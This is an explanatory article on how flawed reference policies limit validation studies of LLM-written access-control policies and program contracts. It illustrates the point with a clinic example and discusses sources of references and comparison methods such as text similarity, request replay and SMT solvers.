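# How the quality of a reference policy limits what a validation study can show

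## Intended, reference and generated policies

An access-control policy is a set of rules for who may do what with which resources, such as which nurses may open a patient's record or which files a program may delete. People have traditionally written these rules by hand in special-purpose languages, and their mistakes can expose data to strangers or lock out legitimate users. Large language models can now do much of this writing by turning a description in ordinary English into rules in a formal language that a computer can enforce.

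Researchers run validation studies to measure how well a model writes policies. They start with a policy they treat as correct, called the reference policy, gold standard or ground truth. They then give the model a description of the same requirements and compare the policy it writes, the generated policy, with the reference. The agreement score measures how closely the two match. A high score is evidence that the generated policy does what the organisation wants only to the extent that the reference does, and people who write reference policies are as fallible as people who write any other policy.

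Companies have begun to use such policies. In March 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a feature that converts plain-English rules into Cedar, its open-source policy language, and then checks each request an AI agent makes to use a tool, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). In the documentation, AWS gives the example of a rule that lets a refund agent process refunds below $500, and tells users to verify that the generated policies match their requirements. A newer service, AWS Greenlight, went into preview in December. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs, staff approve them, and the service blocks any tool call that breaks them, as Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said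 at the launch that mathematical proof keeps agents from ever breaking their "specified" rules, and that Greenlight also infers rules that nobody had written down, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*. The proof doesn't show whether the company wanted the specified rules, and a rule that nobody wrote down can't be checked against a text.

Much of the published case for trusting a model to write policies rests on agreement scores. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) report in *AUTOCEDAR* that their system for writing Cedar policies matched the reference exactly in 89.0% of 200 cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policies directly. Judging what such a score supports requires a fairly exact idea of what a policy is.

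### Requests and permitted sets

*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a function that maps every well-formed request to one of two decisions, permit or deny. A request specifies who is asking (the principal), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the resource) and the circumstances (the context), such as the time of day or the user's location. For example, a doctor on shift might ask to read a particular patient's record. If the doctor goes off shift, or asks to amend the record instead of reading it, that is a different request, and the policy may map it to a different decision.

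The rules in a policy interact, so a single rule seldom settles the decision. Cedar denies requests by default and permits one only when at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Vatsa and Shome's group give the example of a musician who shares a new album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download an embargoed track. When the producer asks for an embargoed track, the request matches both a permit rule and a forbid rule, so Cedar denies it.

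We can treat a policy as the set of requests it permits, since only its decisions matter. Two policies are equivalent if they permit the same requests, even if their wording differs. If one policy permits only some of the requests that another permits, the first is stricter and the second is looser. If each permits a request that the other denies, they are not equivalent and neither is stricter.

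A policy can make two kinds of error on a request. It can permit a request that it should deny. In 2023, for example, Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data by attaching an overly permissive access token to a download link, a case that Mostofa and colleagues cite. A policy can also block legitimate access, which in a hospital may keep clinicians from a record when they need it.

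### The same idea for programs

Programmers have a counterpart to the access policy in the contract. A contract has a precondition, which states what inputs the program admits, and a postcondition, which states what the output must satisfy. The introductory guide to Dafny, a language whose tools prove that code meets its contract, begins with a method that should return the absolute value of a whole number:

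```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures 0 <= y
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition: the result must never be negative. The method needs no precondition, because every whole number has an absolute value. (A method for square roots of ordinary numbers would need one, to rule out negative inputs.)

The postcondition is true of the absolute value but describes it poorly, because a method that always returns 0 also satisfies the contract, and Dafny will prove that it does. The guide fixes this by adding two lines that require the result to equal x when x is zero or more and −x when x is negative, so that only the absolute value satisfies the contract.

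A contract therefore accepts or rejects pairs of inputs and outputs, much as a policy accepts or rejects requests. The one-line contract is looser than the full one because it accepts the pair "input 3, output 0", which the full contract rejects. According to the guide, a Dafny proof shows that the code matches the annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

### What a study measures and what people want to know

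The intended policy is what the people responsible want allowed and forbidden, whether or not anyone has written it down correctly. It is distinct from both the reference policy and the generated policy. The idea is an old one in computer security. In *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us*, Bishop, Engle and colleagues (2008) adopt from earlier work an "Ideal Oracle", which can give the right decision on any combination of person, object, action and circumstance even if nobody has explicitly defined the policy. In their example, Yasmin may read medical records to treat patients but not to sell the contents to insurers. A computer can detect that the account `yasmin` is opening a file, but not who is using the account or why.

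As that example shows, two requests that the intended policy treats differently can reach the system as the same request, and then no policy the system can enforce will give the right decision for both. A study has to fix its list of requests before it compares policies, and that list already omits some distinctions the owners care about.

A validation study compares the generated policy with the reference, but people want to make claims about how it compares with the intended policy. The two comparisons would give the same answer if the reference and the intended policy were equivalent, but usually nobody knows whether they are. Mostofa and colleagues state that they cannot measure consistency with intended behaviour directly, because no explicit record of that behaviour is available and the policies that developers leave in their own repositories are often incomplete, outdated or wrong.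 For program specifications, Lahiri (2026) concludes in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

A published score can be accurate but provide little evidence about whether policies match their owners' intent. In *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had models explain existing AWS policies in English and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. The reference was always the policy being explained. The best reasoning model produced an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, and the best non-reasoning model 45.8%. Only 41 of the 580 policies came from AWS user forums; the rest were mutations of those 41, so no owner had intended them. The experiment is a sound test of whether a model can preserve a policy's behaviour when translating it into English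 and back, but it cannot show whether any forum user's policy did what that user meant.

The AutoCedar experiments come closer to exposing the gap because they contain two standards. AutoCedar first builds a formal target from the English requirements, and a reviewer (a person or another model) approves its pieces. AutoCedar then writes the policy, and a checker verifies it against the target. The researchers also held back a gold policy for each of the 200 cases. They compiled each gold policy from a structured specification before having a model write the English requirement, so here the gold policy can stand in for intent. All 197 policies that AutoCedar completed passed every check against their targets, but 19 differed from the gold policy because the target was wrong. In 16 of those, the target required access that the gold policy denies. Vatsa and colleagues write that the system certifies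 a policy against the reviewed target, not against "organizational truth".

Commercial tools also depend on the quality of the policy. AWS has a product that uses formal logic to check a chatbot's answers against a customer's policy. In its notice *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

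### Three faults in a reference

A reference policy may contain a wrong rule, lack a rule it needs, or use wording that leaves some cases undecided. Xiao and Cai (2026) make a similar distinction in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, which audits nine public benchmarks. They found that some reference answers contradict the written policy, some depend on a rule missing from the material the model sees, and some settle a case that the policy leaves undetermined. It is useful to distinguish these faults because they need different remedies.

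A wrong rule is present in the reference and decides cases incorrectly. In the album example, someone might encode "band members may download any track" by giving each user a role and permitting everyone whose role is "band member". The rule looks right, but it lets members of any band download the album, and the musician meant only members of this band. Vatsa and colleagues point out that no later check in their system can catch the mistake, because they all use the same vocabulary of roles.

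A missing rule is harder to notice, because every line that is there may be correct. Lahiri describes a model-written contract for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires that everything in the result appear in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled the contract "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the contract never requires the common elements to be in the result. Rules can also be missing from agent guardrails. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) compares its policies with an earlier project on medical-record agents, whose researchers hand-coded guardrails for 23 of the 88 rules in their policy. Anyone who used those guardrails as a reference would learn nothing about the other 65 rules.

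A missing rule can make the reference policy too strict or too loose, depending on the kind of rule. In a language that denies by default, a reference missing a permit rule will usually be too strict, and one missing a forbid rule will usually be too loose. A contract missing part of its postcondition is too loose.

Wrong rules and missing rules both produce reference errors, which are cases that the reference policy decides differently from the intended policy. Open cases are different because the written policy does not settle them, so more than one decision is defensible. Lahiri gives the example of applying the instruction "remove duplicates" to the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One reader keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. An access rule is open in the same way when a document lists several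 groups who may see a file but does not say whether the list is complete. When AutoCedar finds such a list, it prompts the reviewer for an answer, and quite possibly nobody in the organisation had decided before then. Real policy owners therefore sometimes have to decide when they are asked, whereas the Ideal Oracle already has an answer for every case.

If the reference fixes one reading of an open case, a generated policy that adopts the other reading loses marks. Even if the reference uses the reading its owners prefer, and so contains no error, this is unfair to the model, which had no way to determine their preference. Audits have found faults like these in references already in use. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (May 2026) counts 80 faulty reference specifications in one benchmark for verified programs, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces some apparent errors by airline-booking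 agents to ambiguous clauses.

### A running example

Suppose a clinic's record system can receive exactly 1,000 different requests, each combining a staff member, an action, a patient's record and a circumstance. For simplicity, every request counts equally, although in a real clinic some requests arrive hourly and others never, and a wrong decision on one record may do far more harm than on another.

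The intended policy permits 100 of the 1,000 requests and denies the other 900. An administrator wrote a reference policy, and a model wrote a policy from the clinic's English guidelines. These two policies compare with the intended policy as follows.

| Policy | Permits | Rightly permits | Wrongly permits | Wrongly denies | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
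| Reference | 113 | 95 | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Generated | 104 | 95 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The reference's 18 wrong permissions might come from a rule that lets staff keep access after they leave a patient's care team. Its five wrong denials might occur because the administrator forgot to add a rule for staff who are covering for colleagues. Both policies wrongly permit some requests and wrongly deny others, so neither is simply stricter or looser than the intended one.

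In a real study, researchers have the reference and generated policies and can count where the two differ, but they cannot fill in the four columns on the right, which require knowing the intended policy. Those columns show that the generated policy is the better of the two. It will still score imperfectly against the reference, because it permits 104 requests and the reference permits 113, so the two must disagree on at least nine. How much they disagree depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same requests, which the table does not show.

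## Choosing or building the reference policy

The clinic's administrator wrote a reference policy with 23 errors. Exporting the rules that the clinic's old system already enforced, or borrowing a policy from a similar clinic, would have produced different errors. Researchers face a similar choice, and what a match with the reference means depends on which source they pick.

### Policies collected from users

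Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could write policies in the language that AWS customers use to control access to their cloud accounts. They used 47 policies as ground truth. Forty came from AWS user forums, where people had posted them for feedback or troubleshooting, and the researchers made the other seven by hand.

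People often ask for help with a policy because it doesn't do what they want. For *CloudFix*, Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) searched 9,968 posts on an AWS forum for policies that had failed or needed correction. They ended up with 282 that were well formed but, in their classification, "semantically broken", along with only 45 repairs accepted by the forum's community. Because they were searching for faulty policies, we can't use these numbers to estimate how many of the forty earlier policies were faulty. The numbers do suggest that a policy posted on a forum is weak evidence of what its author wanted, and that a corrected version usually isn't available to replace it.

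The prompts in the GPT-4 study create a separate problem. A software engineer wrote a general description of the requests that each of the 47 policies allows or denies, and GPT-4 had to write a policy from that description. The test didn't use the forum users' own accounts of what they wanted. This is circular, because the requirement comes from the reference. Suppose a user meant to give a colleague access to one folder but opened the whole store by mistake. The engineer would describe access to the whole store, and a generated policy that opened it would count as a perfect match. A policy that opened only the folder the user intended would be marked wrong.

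Mismatches are hard to interpret as well. With the general descriptions, most of GPT-4's policies allowed some requests that the reference denied and denied others that it allowed. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers inspected these policies and blamed imprecise descriptions. When they repeated the test with descriptions in a structured notation, using lines such as `ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/`, they got a more precise policy in most cases. The reference policies and the model were the same both times, so the improvement came from the engineer putting more of each reference into the prompt.

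A match shows that the model can recover the text of a policy, but not that it can recover the intent behind it. The same was true of the earlier experiment where models rebuilt policies from their own explanations.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, argue that the difficulty is general, and call it the "Verifiable Synthesis Paradox". If an administrator provides a complete and unambiguous specification, existing tools can compile it and nobody needs a language model. If the specification is ambiguous, there is no ground truth against which to check the model's interpretation. This second claim seems too strong, because someone who writes an ambiguous sentence may still have a definite intention, and a researcher can ask them about it. But it does follow that the ground truth for an ambiguous text has to come from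 outside the text, so a forum policy can't supply it if nobody has consulted the author.

### Policies from repositories and live systems

Policies that developers keep with their own software look more promising, since somebody presumably relies on them. Mostofa and colleagues collected 228 GitHub repositories that use the policy languages Cedar, Rego or OpenFGA. They ran each language's official validator, which checks properties like syntax and types but can't check whether a policy does what anyone intended. The failure rates were high, but the three rates count different things.

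| Language | Unit counted | Total | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Permit or forbid statements | 3,890 | 2,167 | 55.7% |
| Rego | Policies | 15,131 | 7,967 | 52.7% |
| OpenFGA | Authorization models | 360 | 146 | 40.6% |

The rows don't count repositories, so one project with hundreds of faulty statements could account for a large part of a row. The 55.7% figure is therefore not the share of projects using Cedar that have broken policies. Of the 53 Cedar repositories, 36 had at least one valid statement. In 20, every statement was valid and the policy returned a decision on every test request.

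A policy can also fail validation even if its rules give the right access decisions. Four OpenFGA files from a monitoring platform with 75,000 GitHub stars failed validation, but passed once the researchers added a small configuration file, without changing the rules. Three files in another repository depended on missing type definitions, and the researchers did not repair them. Mostofa and colleagues conclude that repository policies are not reliable ground truth. The failure counts support this insofar as a researcher can't score anything against a policy that won't run, but they don't measure how many rules give the wrong decision.

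Policies that do run can be far too loose. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) examined real cloud applications and found that 184, or 23.3%, had at least one wildcard permission, which covers every action that fits a pattern. Ten had a wildcard that covered every action on every AWS service. According to Hall and colleagues, administrators commonly grant broad permissions first, to avoid blocking anything by accident, and try to narrow them later. Staff complain when they can't do their work but rarely complain about access they don't need, so policies in use are likely to have more wrong permissions than wrong denials. If a policy with a wildcard is the reference, a model that grants only what the application needs will score worse than one that copies the wildcard.

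A disagreement with a repository policy can be hard to judge, as one of Reparo's case studies shows. In a photo-sharing application, the developers' rule lets a single named user, JoePublic, view an album called DoePublicPhotos, while the generated rule lets any logged-in user view it. The generated rule is too loose when scored against the repository. The researchers call it an improvement that extends access to the intended population. The album's name supports their reading, but they inferred that population from the repository rather than learning it from the developers.

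The same doubt applies to the overall agreement figures. In the 20 repositories with complete valid policies, Claude Sonnet 5's policies agreed with the developers' on 86.5% of 1,450 requests, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreed on 83.9%. The disagreements include an unknown mix of model and developer mistakes. A match shows that the model reproduced what the developers did, which is useful evidence if the developers were careful.

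### Policies written by experts

A research team can also ask specialists to write the reference. For *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) used reference policies written by security engineers for two in-house applications of language models, one for human resources (HR) and one for a security operations centre. Their system reads design documents, picks out the sentences that state security rules, and sorts them into four categories, such as inputs the application should accept and outputs it should block. The best of the four models, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the engineers' rules (its recall) for the HR application and 19.4% for the security operations centre.

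By that measure, the system missed nearly half the rules for one application and four-fifths for the other. But the security engineers who reviewed the guardrails for the two applications asked for changes rather than rejecting them, and both went into use "after minimal changes". There are several possible explanations for this discrepancy.

The engineers' rules may overlap. If a guardrail already restricts the HR assistant to resolved HR cases, a separate rule against reading sales records adds little, and a model that misses the second rule has lower recall but allows no extra access. The engineers may also have included rules they knew from experience that no model could have found by reading the design documents. Or the scoring may have counted a rule as missed when the model worded or divided it differently.

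Other explanations are less favorable to the guardrails. The reviewers may not have noticed the missing rules, since a draft shows only the rules it contains. "Minimal changes" might also mean a few short edits that restored the most important missing rules.

Finally, the reviewers may have been judging something other than recall. Recall was measured on a list of extracted rules, whereas the reviewers were looking at finished prompts that tell a second model what to block. With those prompts, GPT-4o classified 73% of test inputs correctly for HR and 70% for security. Kholkar and Ahuja argue that this accuracy is good enough for a first line of defence that passes ambiguous cases to people. An engineer could approve a guardrail for that purpose without thinking it complete.

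If the rules overlap, the gold policy makes the system look worse than it is, but if the reviewers overlooked omissions, the decision to deploy makes it look better than it is. Someone could find out which is true by testing the deployed guardrail on the requests that each missed rule was meant to stop. Outsiders can't do this because the company's documents are confidential.

Security engineers can judge better than forum users what an application should allow, so a match with their policy is stronger evidence that the model's policy is right. The match still shows only that the model found what those engineers thought of and wrote down.

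### Policies compiled from a specification

The 200 gold policies in the AutoCedar study came from a more controlled process. Vatsa and colleagues designed outlines for 43 application domains by hand, used a language model to add actions and rules, and reviewed the results themselves. They then sampled combinations of rules and conditions and filled in concrete values to produce 200 structured specifications. A conventional compiler, not a language model, translated each specification into a Cedar policy and a schema, which declares the kinds of people, actions and resources that a policy may mention. Finally, a language model rewrote each specification as an organisation's requirement in English.

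The policy and the English text therefore both come from the same specification. This is an advantage over the forum study, because the specification separately records what the policy should do, and the researchers can check one compiler instead of 200 handwritten policies. But the English text is still not independent of the policy. The model that wrote it had a complete specification to work from, and Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting prose is more explicit than real requirements documents. A clinic's guidelines, for example, would leave more unstated.

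AutoCedar and direct generation used the same model, text and schema, so AutoCedar's lead of 178 matches to 132 is good evidence that its procedure helps when requirements are explicit. It is weaker evidence of the success rate to expect with a real organisation's documents.

Most of the 19 faulty targets required access that the gold policy denies, which is the more dangerous error. Two instead ruled out access that the policy permits, and one made both errors.

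AutoCedar may have misread the English in these cases, or the model that wrote the English may have dropped or blurred a condition. In the second case, AutoCedar read the text correctly, but the gold policy contains something that is no longer in the text. The counts don't show which happened, but a person could tell by comparing the 19 texts with their specifications.

In a different test, Vatsa and colleagues evaluated AutoCedar using 316 requests and expected decisions that they derived from other people's annotations. An earlier project, RAGent, had released requirements documents for a course-registration system, a conference-management system and a medical-records system, with the access rules annotated. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. The schemas from direct generation could express 253, and its policies decided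 109 of those correctly.

The success rate depends on whether requests that a schema can't express count as failures. AutoCedar's rate is 84.8% if they do and 99.3% if they are left out. The corresponding rates for direct generation are 34.5% and 43.1%.

This test avoids the circularity of writing requirements from the answer, because the documents came first and outsiders labelled them afterwards. A match shows that the policy agrees with the annotators' reading of the documents. The researchers acknowledge that they still had to use their own judgement to turn each annotated rule into a concrete request. If the documents leave out a rule that the hospital or university wanted, the annotations will too.

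### Policies planted by the experimenter

Researchers can invent a reference policy instead of asking what anyone wanted. They use it to generate a record of decisions, then test whether a method can recover the policy from that record. This is common in policy mining, which infers rules from access logs or lists of permissions. Bui, Matricia and colleagues (2025) explain in *ABAC Lab* that the mining method is not given the invented rules, which are used only for scoring.

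Real logs are a poor substitute for a reference policy. A well-known data set from Amazon records whether employees' requests for resources were permitted or denied, but it includes no rules to score against. In another real data set, some users with identical recorded attributes have different permissions, so no policy based on those attributes could reproduce the permissions exactly.

More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, invented 15 users and 15 resources with various attributes, created ten random rules, and applied them to every user-resource pair to produce a table of 225 decisions. They made five of these tables, with different proportions of permissions, and asked models from Google and OpenAI for a short set of rules that would reproduce each one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on all five, while ChatGPT did poorly on three. Accuracy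 fell on larger tables.

A planted policy is an exact reference for the decisions, but many sets of rules can produce the same decisions, and no one can tell from a log which set the policy's author had in mind. On the table with the fewest permissions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an accuracy of 1.00 with two rules, where the experimenters had used ten. A study that compared the model's rules with the original ten would have failed it despite that accuracy.

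Rerunning prompts also raised the scores. When a result had an accuracy or precision below 0.9, or merely listed the permissions one by one, More and Sural ran the prompt again and kept the better result. This required knowing the right answer, so a clinic with nothing to compare against wouldn't know when to rerun a prompt and should expect somewhat worse results.

With a planted policy, researchers could fill in every column of the clinic table, because the reference and the intended policy are the same by definition. But the organisation is invented, and its random rules have no purpose. Nobody has patched them over the years to deal with a merger or a complaint.

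Researchers can make the exercise more realistic by using incomplete or noisy logs. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020) describes experiments with a handwritten healthcare policy and random policies, using logs that kept only a random 10% of their entries or had random noise added. Real mistakes tend to be less random. If a clinic forgets to include its rule for staff who cover for colleagues, the same people are locked out every time, and a mining method could easily treat the mistake as a rule.

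### Decisions taken from an existing implementation

A working system can also supply the correct answers for a test. Chernov (2026) used one in *Brain API* to test a prototype that applies policies to the actions of AI agents. Cedar's published example policies come without expected decisions, so Chernov sent 81 requests from a streaming-service example to Cedar's own command-line program and treated its answers as correct. The prototype's answers matched on 78 requests, including all 71 denials but only seven of the ten permissions. Chernov warns that this method "inherits whatever that implementation does", even on requests that its developers never considered.

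Two kinds of mistake can enter the reference in this way. Cedar's program might apply a policy incorrectly, though this is unlikely. The example policy might also differ from what a streaming company would want, which the program cannot detect.

In the clinic, the second kind would matter more. Suppose the old system lets staff keep access after they leave a patient's care team. If its decisions become the reference, those wrong permissions count as correct, and a new policy that removes them scores lower. The old system is still the right reference if the clinic only wants to move its rules to a new language without changing anyone's access.

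Expectations that somebody has written down separately are more informative than a program's output. Chernov's other test used Gatekeeper, a library of policies for Kubernetes, which many companies use to run programs across groups of machines. Gatekeeper's test suite records whether each sample configuration should be admitted. The prototype at first matched 37 of 42 verdicts. All five mismatches involved exemptions, and they led Chernov to a gap in the prototype's rule language, which couldn't express the rule that a component is forbidden unless that same component is exempt.

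After Chernov fixed the gap, the prototype matched all 42 verdicts. This score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chernov had used the same cases to guide the repair. It would take new cases to show that the repaired prototype handles exemptions in general.

### How to choose

When choosing a reference policy or judging someone else's, it helps to ask who wrote it, what they based it on, why they wrote it, and whether they worked independently of the generator.

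It matters who writes the reference policy because some people can decide what the policy should be and others can only interpret it. The clinic's head of records can rule that covering staff should have access, while an outside annotator can only say whether the guidelines mention it. An engineer who has worked on the system for years may have the authority to make some decisions, and a study should state which ones.

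A reference policy is limited by the material its author works from. If the administrator writes it from the same English guidelines that the model receives, any rule missing from the guidelines will probably be missing from both policies, and they will agree despite the omission. If someone instead writes the guidelines from the reference, the model gets an unusually complete text. The clinic would learn more from a reference whose author could also consult the staff who run the wards.

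A reference policy can be correct but still unsuitable because it was made for a different purpose. Chernov considered using 7,600 of Cedar's own tests, each with a recorded decision, but rejected them. A program had generated them to exercise as much of Cedar's code as possible. That makes them good tests of Cedar, but many of the policies were trivial or bizarre, such as one that permits everything when "true" is true, so they are poor examples of what an organisation would want.

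Independence is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Mostofa and colleagues had no trustworthy reference, so they had one model write each policy and a model from a different company write test requests with expected decisions. Both models worked from the same code, comments and documentation, so the researchers warn that the models' errors may be correlated. A misleading comment could lead both to the same mistake, and their agreement would look like success.

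Their procedure was also biased. When a policy and a test disagreed, the system rechecked the evidence and corrected the test if the test was wrong, but it did not recheck expected decisions on which the two agreed. This removes mistakes that lower the score but leaves shared mistakes in place. The researchers partly made up for this by having two people review a random sample of 390 tests, of which between 91.5% and 96.9% were correct, depending on the language. But the reviewers used the same repository evidence, so they couldn't have caught errors in it.

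The right reference policy depends on what the clinic wants to claim. A planted or compiled policy is enough to show that the model can translate clear rules accurately. The old system's decisions are enough to show that a migration changes nobody's access. If the clinic wants to claim that the new policy allows what it wants, someone with the authority to speak for the clinic has to write the reference, and should do so before seeing the model's output.

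## Comparing a generated policy with the reference

The clinic can compare the model's policy with the reference policy in three ways. It can measure how similar the two texts are, run a list of requests through both policies and count matching decisions, or use a program that analyzes every possible request at once. Some of these methods can find far more differences than others. None of them can show which policy is wrong when the two differ, because all three treat the reference as correct.

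### Comparing the text

A text-similarity score measures how many words, symbols or phrases the generated policy shares with the reference. It is easy to compute but doesn't reliably show whether the policies behave alike, because a few characters can change who gets access. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of an organisation that wants to let developers read its project files. The rule should cover `project-data/*`, where the asterisk stands for any text, but a model might write `project-*`. The two rules look almost the same, but the second would also give developers access to a folder called `project-payroll`.

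Similar descriptions can also hide such differences. In Vatsa and colleagues' experiment, models rebuilt policies from their own explanations and then explained the rebuilt policies. The reasoning models all scored between 90.7% and 96.0% for similarity between the two explanations, but for one of them, only 36.0% of the rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals.

Text similarity can also be low when the meaning is the same. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts written in Lean, a language for stating and checking proofs. One task, from the benchmark *VERINA* (2025), was to find the largest whole number whose square is no more than N. The generated contract and the reference imposed the same two bounds, and an automatic check proved the contracts equivalent. They scored only 0.44 out of 1 for shared names and operators because they were laid out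 differently.

A triangle-area task from another benchmark scored higher, at 0.69, even though the generated and reference contracts disagreed. Because of a misplaced condition, the reference constrained the answer only when the side had length zero. For a triangle with side 2 and height 3, the reference would accept an area of 999, while the generated contract required 3.

The score from this method therefore depends on the reference's wording as well as its decisions. A model scores higher for copying a faulty rule word for word than for stating a correct rule in its own way. Another model can act as judge and disregard differences in wording, but *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports that such judges miss errors that running test cases reveals.

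### Replaying requests

To compare behaviour, a researcher can prepare a list of requests with expected decisions, run the requests through the generated policy and count the matches. The expected decisions may come from a reference policy, or somebody may write them directly.

Vatsa and colleagues used this method in their study of GPT-4. They gave the model 100 lists of requests marked "allow" or "deny" and asked for a policy that followed each list. When they replayed the same requests, the policies gave the correct result for 83.82% of them on average. This is a modest result because each list had 30 to 150 requests to allow but only 5 to 20 to deny. On a list in the middle of both ranges, a policy that allowed everything would score about 88%. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of request would expose such a policy.

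A replay can reveal a difference between two policies only if the replayed requests include one that the policies decide differently. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) provides an example from a benchmark in which AI agents handle simulated airline customers. The airline has a written policy, but its booking tools do not enforce all of it. A model turned the written policy into 16 rules for blocking forbidden changes to bookings, and the researchers compared these with a reference set they had audited by hand.

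The researchers wrote 33 checks with expected results based on the reference, and the generated rules passed 32. The failed check showed that the generated rules lacked the reference's ban on paying for a flight change with a travel certificate. Replaying the benchmark's recorded conversations did not reveal this gap, because the generated rules behaved exactly like the reference throughout. Either no agent in those conversations tried to pay for a change with a certificate, or another rule blocked every attempt.

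Two further replays in the same study could not have found the gap either. In one, the researchers ran the rules over 49 booking changes from the benchmark's model solutions, and the rules blocked none. All 49 were supposed to go through, so this replay could reveal only rules that were too strict. In the other, they searched 100 conversations in which the rules had been active and found no forbidden changes. They searched with the same generated rules, so a payment by certificate would not have counted as forbidden.

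The individual check caught the omission because somebody had thought of the certificate and written a case for it. If the audited reference had lacked the rule too, the expected result would have been to let the payment through, and the generated rules would have passed all 33 checks.

Access logs have the same limitation. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) tested whether a model could recover nine planted rules from a log of decisions. In one run, the model recovered eight exactly and proposed a looser version of the ninth. Both versions covered the same 54 permitted requests, so nothing in the log favoured the correct one, but the looser version wrongly permitted one request that the researchers had kept out of the log for testing.

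A well-chosen list of test requests reveals more than a long one. Mostofa and colleagues instructed their test-writing model to create pairs of requests that differ in a single condition, such as who owns a book, so that one should be allowed and the other denied. Their system also reported which rules in the generated policy no test had exercised, and the model then wrote more tests for those rules. This method can't identify rules that are missing from the generated policy, so a researcher who has a reference should also check that the tests exercise every rule in the reference.

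### Comparing every request with a solver

For many access policies, a researcher can avoid choosing requests altogether. A program translates each policy into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy permits. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, then looks for a request on which the policies differ. Vatsa and colleagues describe two checks. If G stands for the generated policy and R for the reference, they are:

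- G ∧ ¬R: is there a request that the generated policy permits and the reference denies?
- R ∧ ¬G: is there a request that the reference permits and the generated policy denies?

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A formula is satisfiable if at least one request makes it true. The two answers together give four possible outcomes.

| G ∧ ¬R satisfiable? | R ∧ ¬G satisfiable? | Generated policy compared with the reference |
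|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent |
| No | Yes | Stricter |
| Yes | No | Looser |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable |

Suppose the reference covers `project-data/*` and the generated policy covers `project-*`. In the first check, the solver could return a request to read `project-payroll/salaries`, which only the generated policy permits. In the second, it would find no request, because every name that begins with `project-data/` also begins with `project-`. The generated policy is therefore looser. The returned request is also useful on its own, because an administrator can look at it and decide whether anyone should have that access.

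AWS offers a tool that sorts pairs of Cedar policies into these same four categories. It can do so reliably because Cedar's designers limited what the language can express so that a solver can determine how two policies compare.

The clinic's reference permits nine more requests than the generated policy, which rules out "equivalent" and "looser". The outcome is "stricter" if the reference permits all 104 requests that the generated policy permits, and "incomparable" otherwise. Here, "stricter" would mean that the model had avoided nine of the administrator's wrong permissions, so it would not be a fault in the generated policy.

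The category does not show how large a difference is. Two policies that differ on one request get the same label as two that differ on thousands. Vatsa and colleagues suggest counting the requests that satisfy each formula, which a specialized solver can do. The count can mislead, because it gives every possible request the same weight. For example, a stray asterisk may permit access to a huge number of possible file names in a folder that contains three files.

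A solver covers every request that the formulas can describe, but they leave out Yasmin's reasons for opening a record. The comparison also treats every decision in the reference as correct. A policy that a solver proved equivalent to the clinic's reference would make all 23 of the reference's errors.

### Comparing contracts

Comparing contracts takes four checks instead of two, because a contract has both a precondition and a postcondition. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out these checks for Verus, a tool that proves that Rust programs meet their contracts. Let P and Q be the generated precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ those of the reference. The arrow in the table means "implies".

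| Implication | What it means | What the generated contract may be doing if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | The generated contract admits every input the reference admits | Excluding inputs that the reference admits |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | The reference accepts every output the generated contract accepts | Accepting outputs that the reference rejects |
| P ⇒ P₀ | The reference admits every input the generated contract admits | Admitting inputs that the reference excludes |
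| Q₀ ⇒ Q | The generated contract accepts every output the reference accepts | Rejecting outputs that the reference accepts |

If the first two implications hold, the generated contract is equivalent to the reference or stricter. If the last two hold, it is equivalent or looser. If all four hold, the contracts are equivalent.

A contract becomes stricter when its precondition admits more inputs, even though an access policy becomes looser when it permits more requests. A program may return anything for inputs outside the precondition, so if the precondition admits more inputs, the contract constrains the program's output in more cases.

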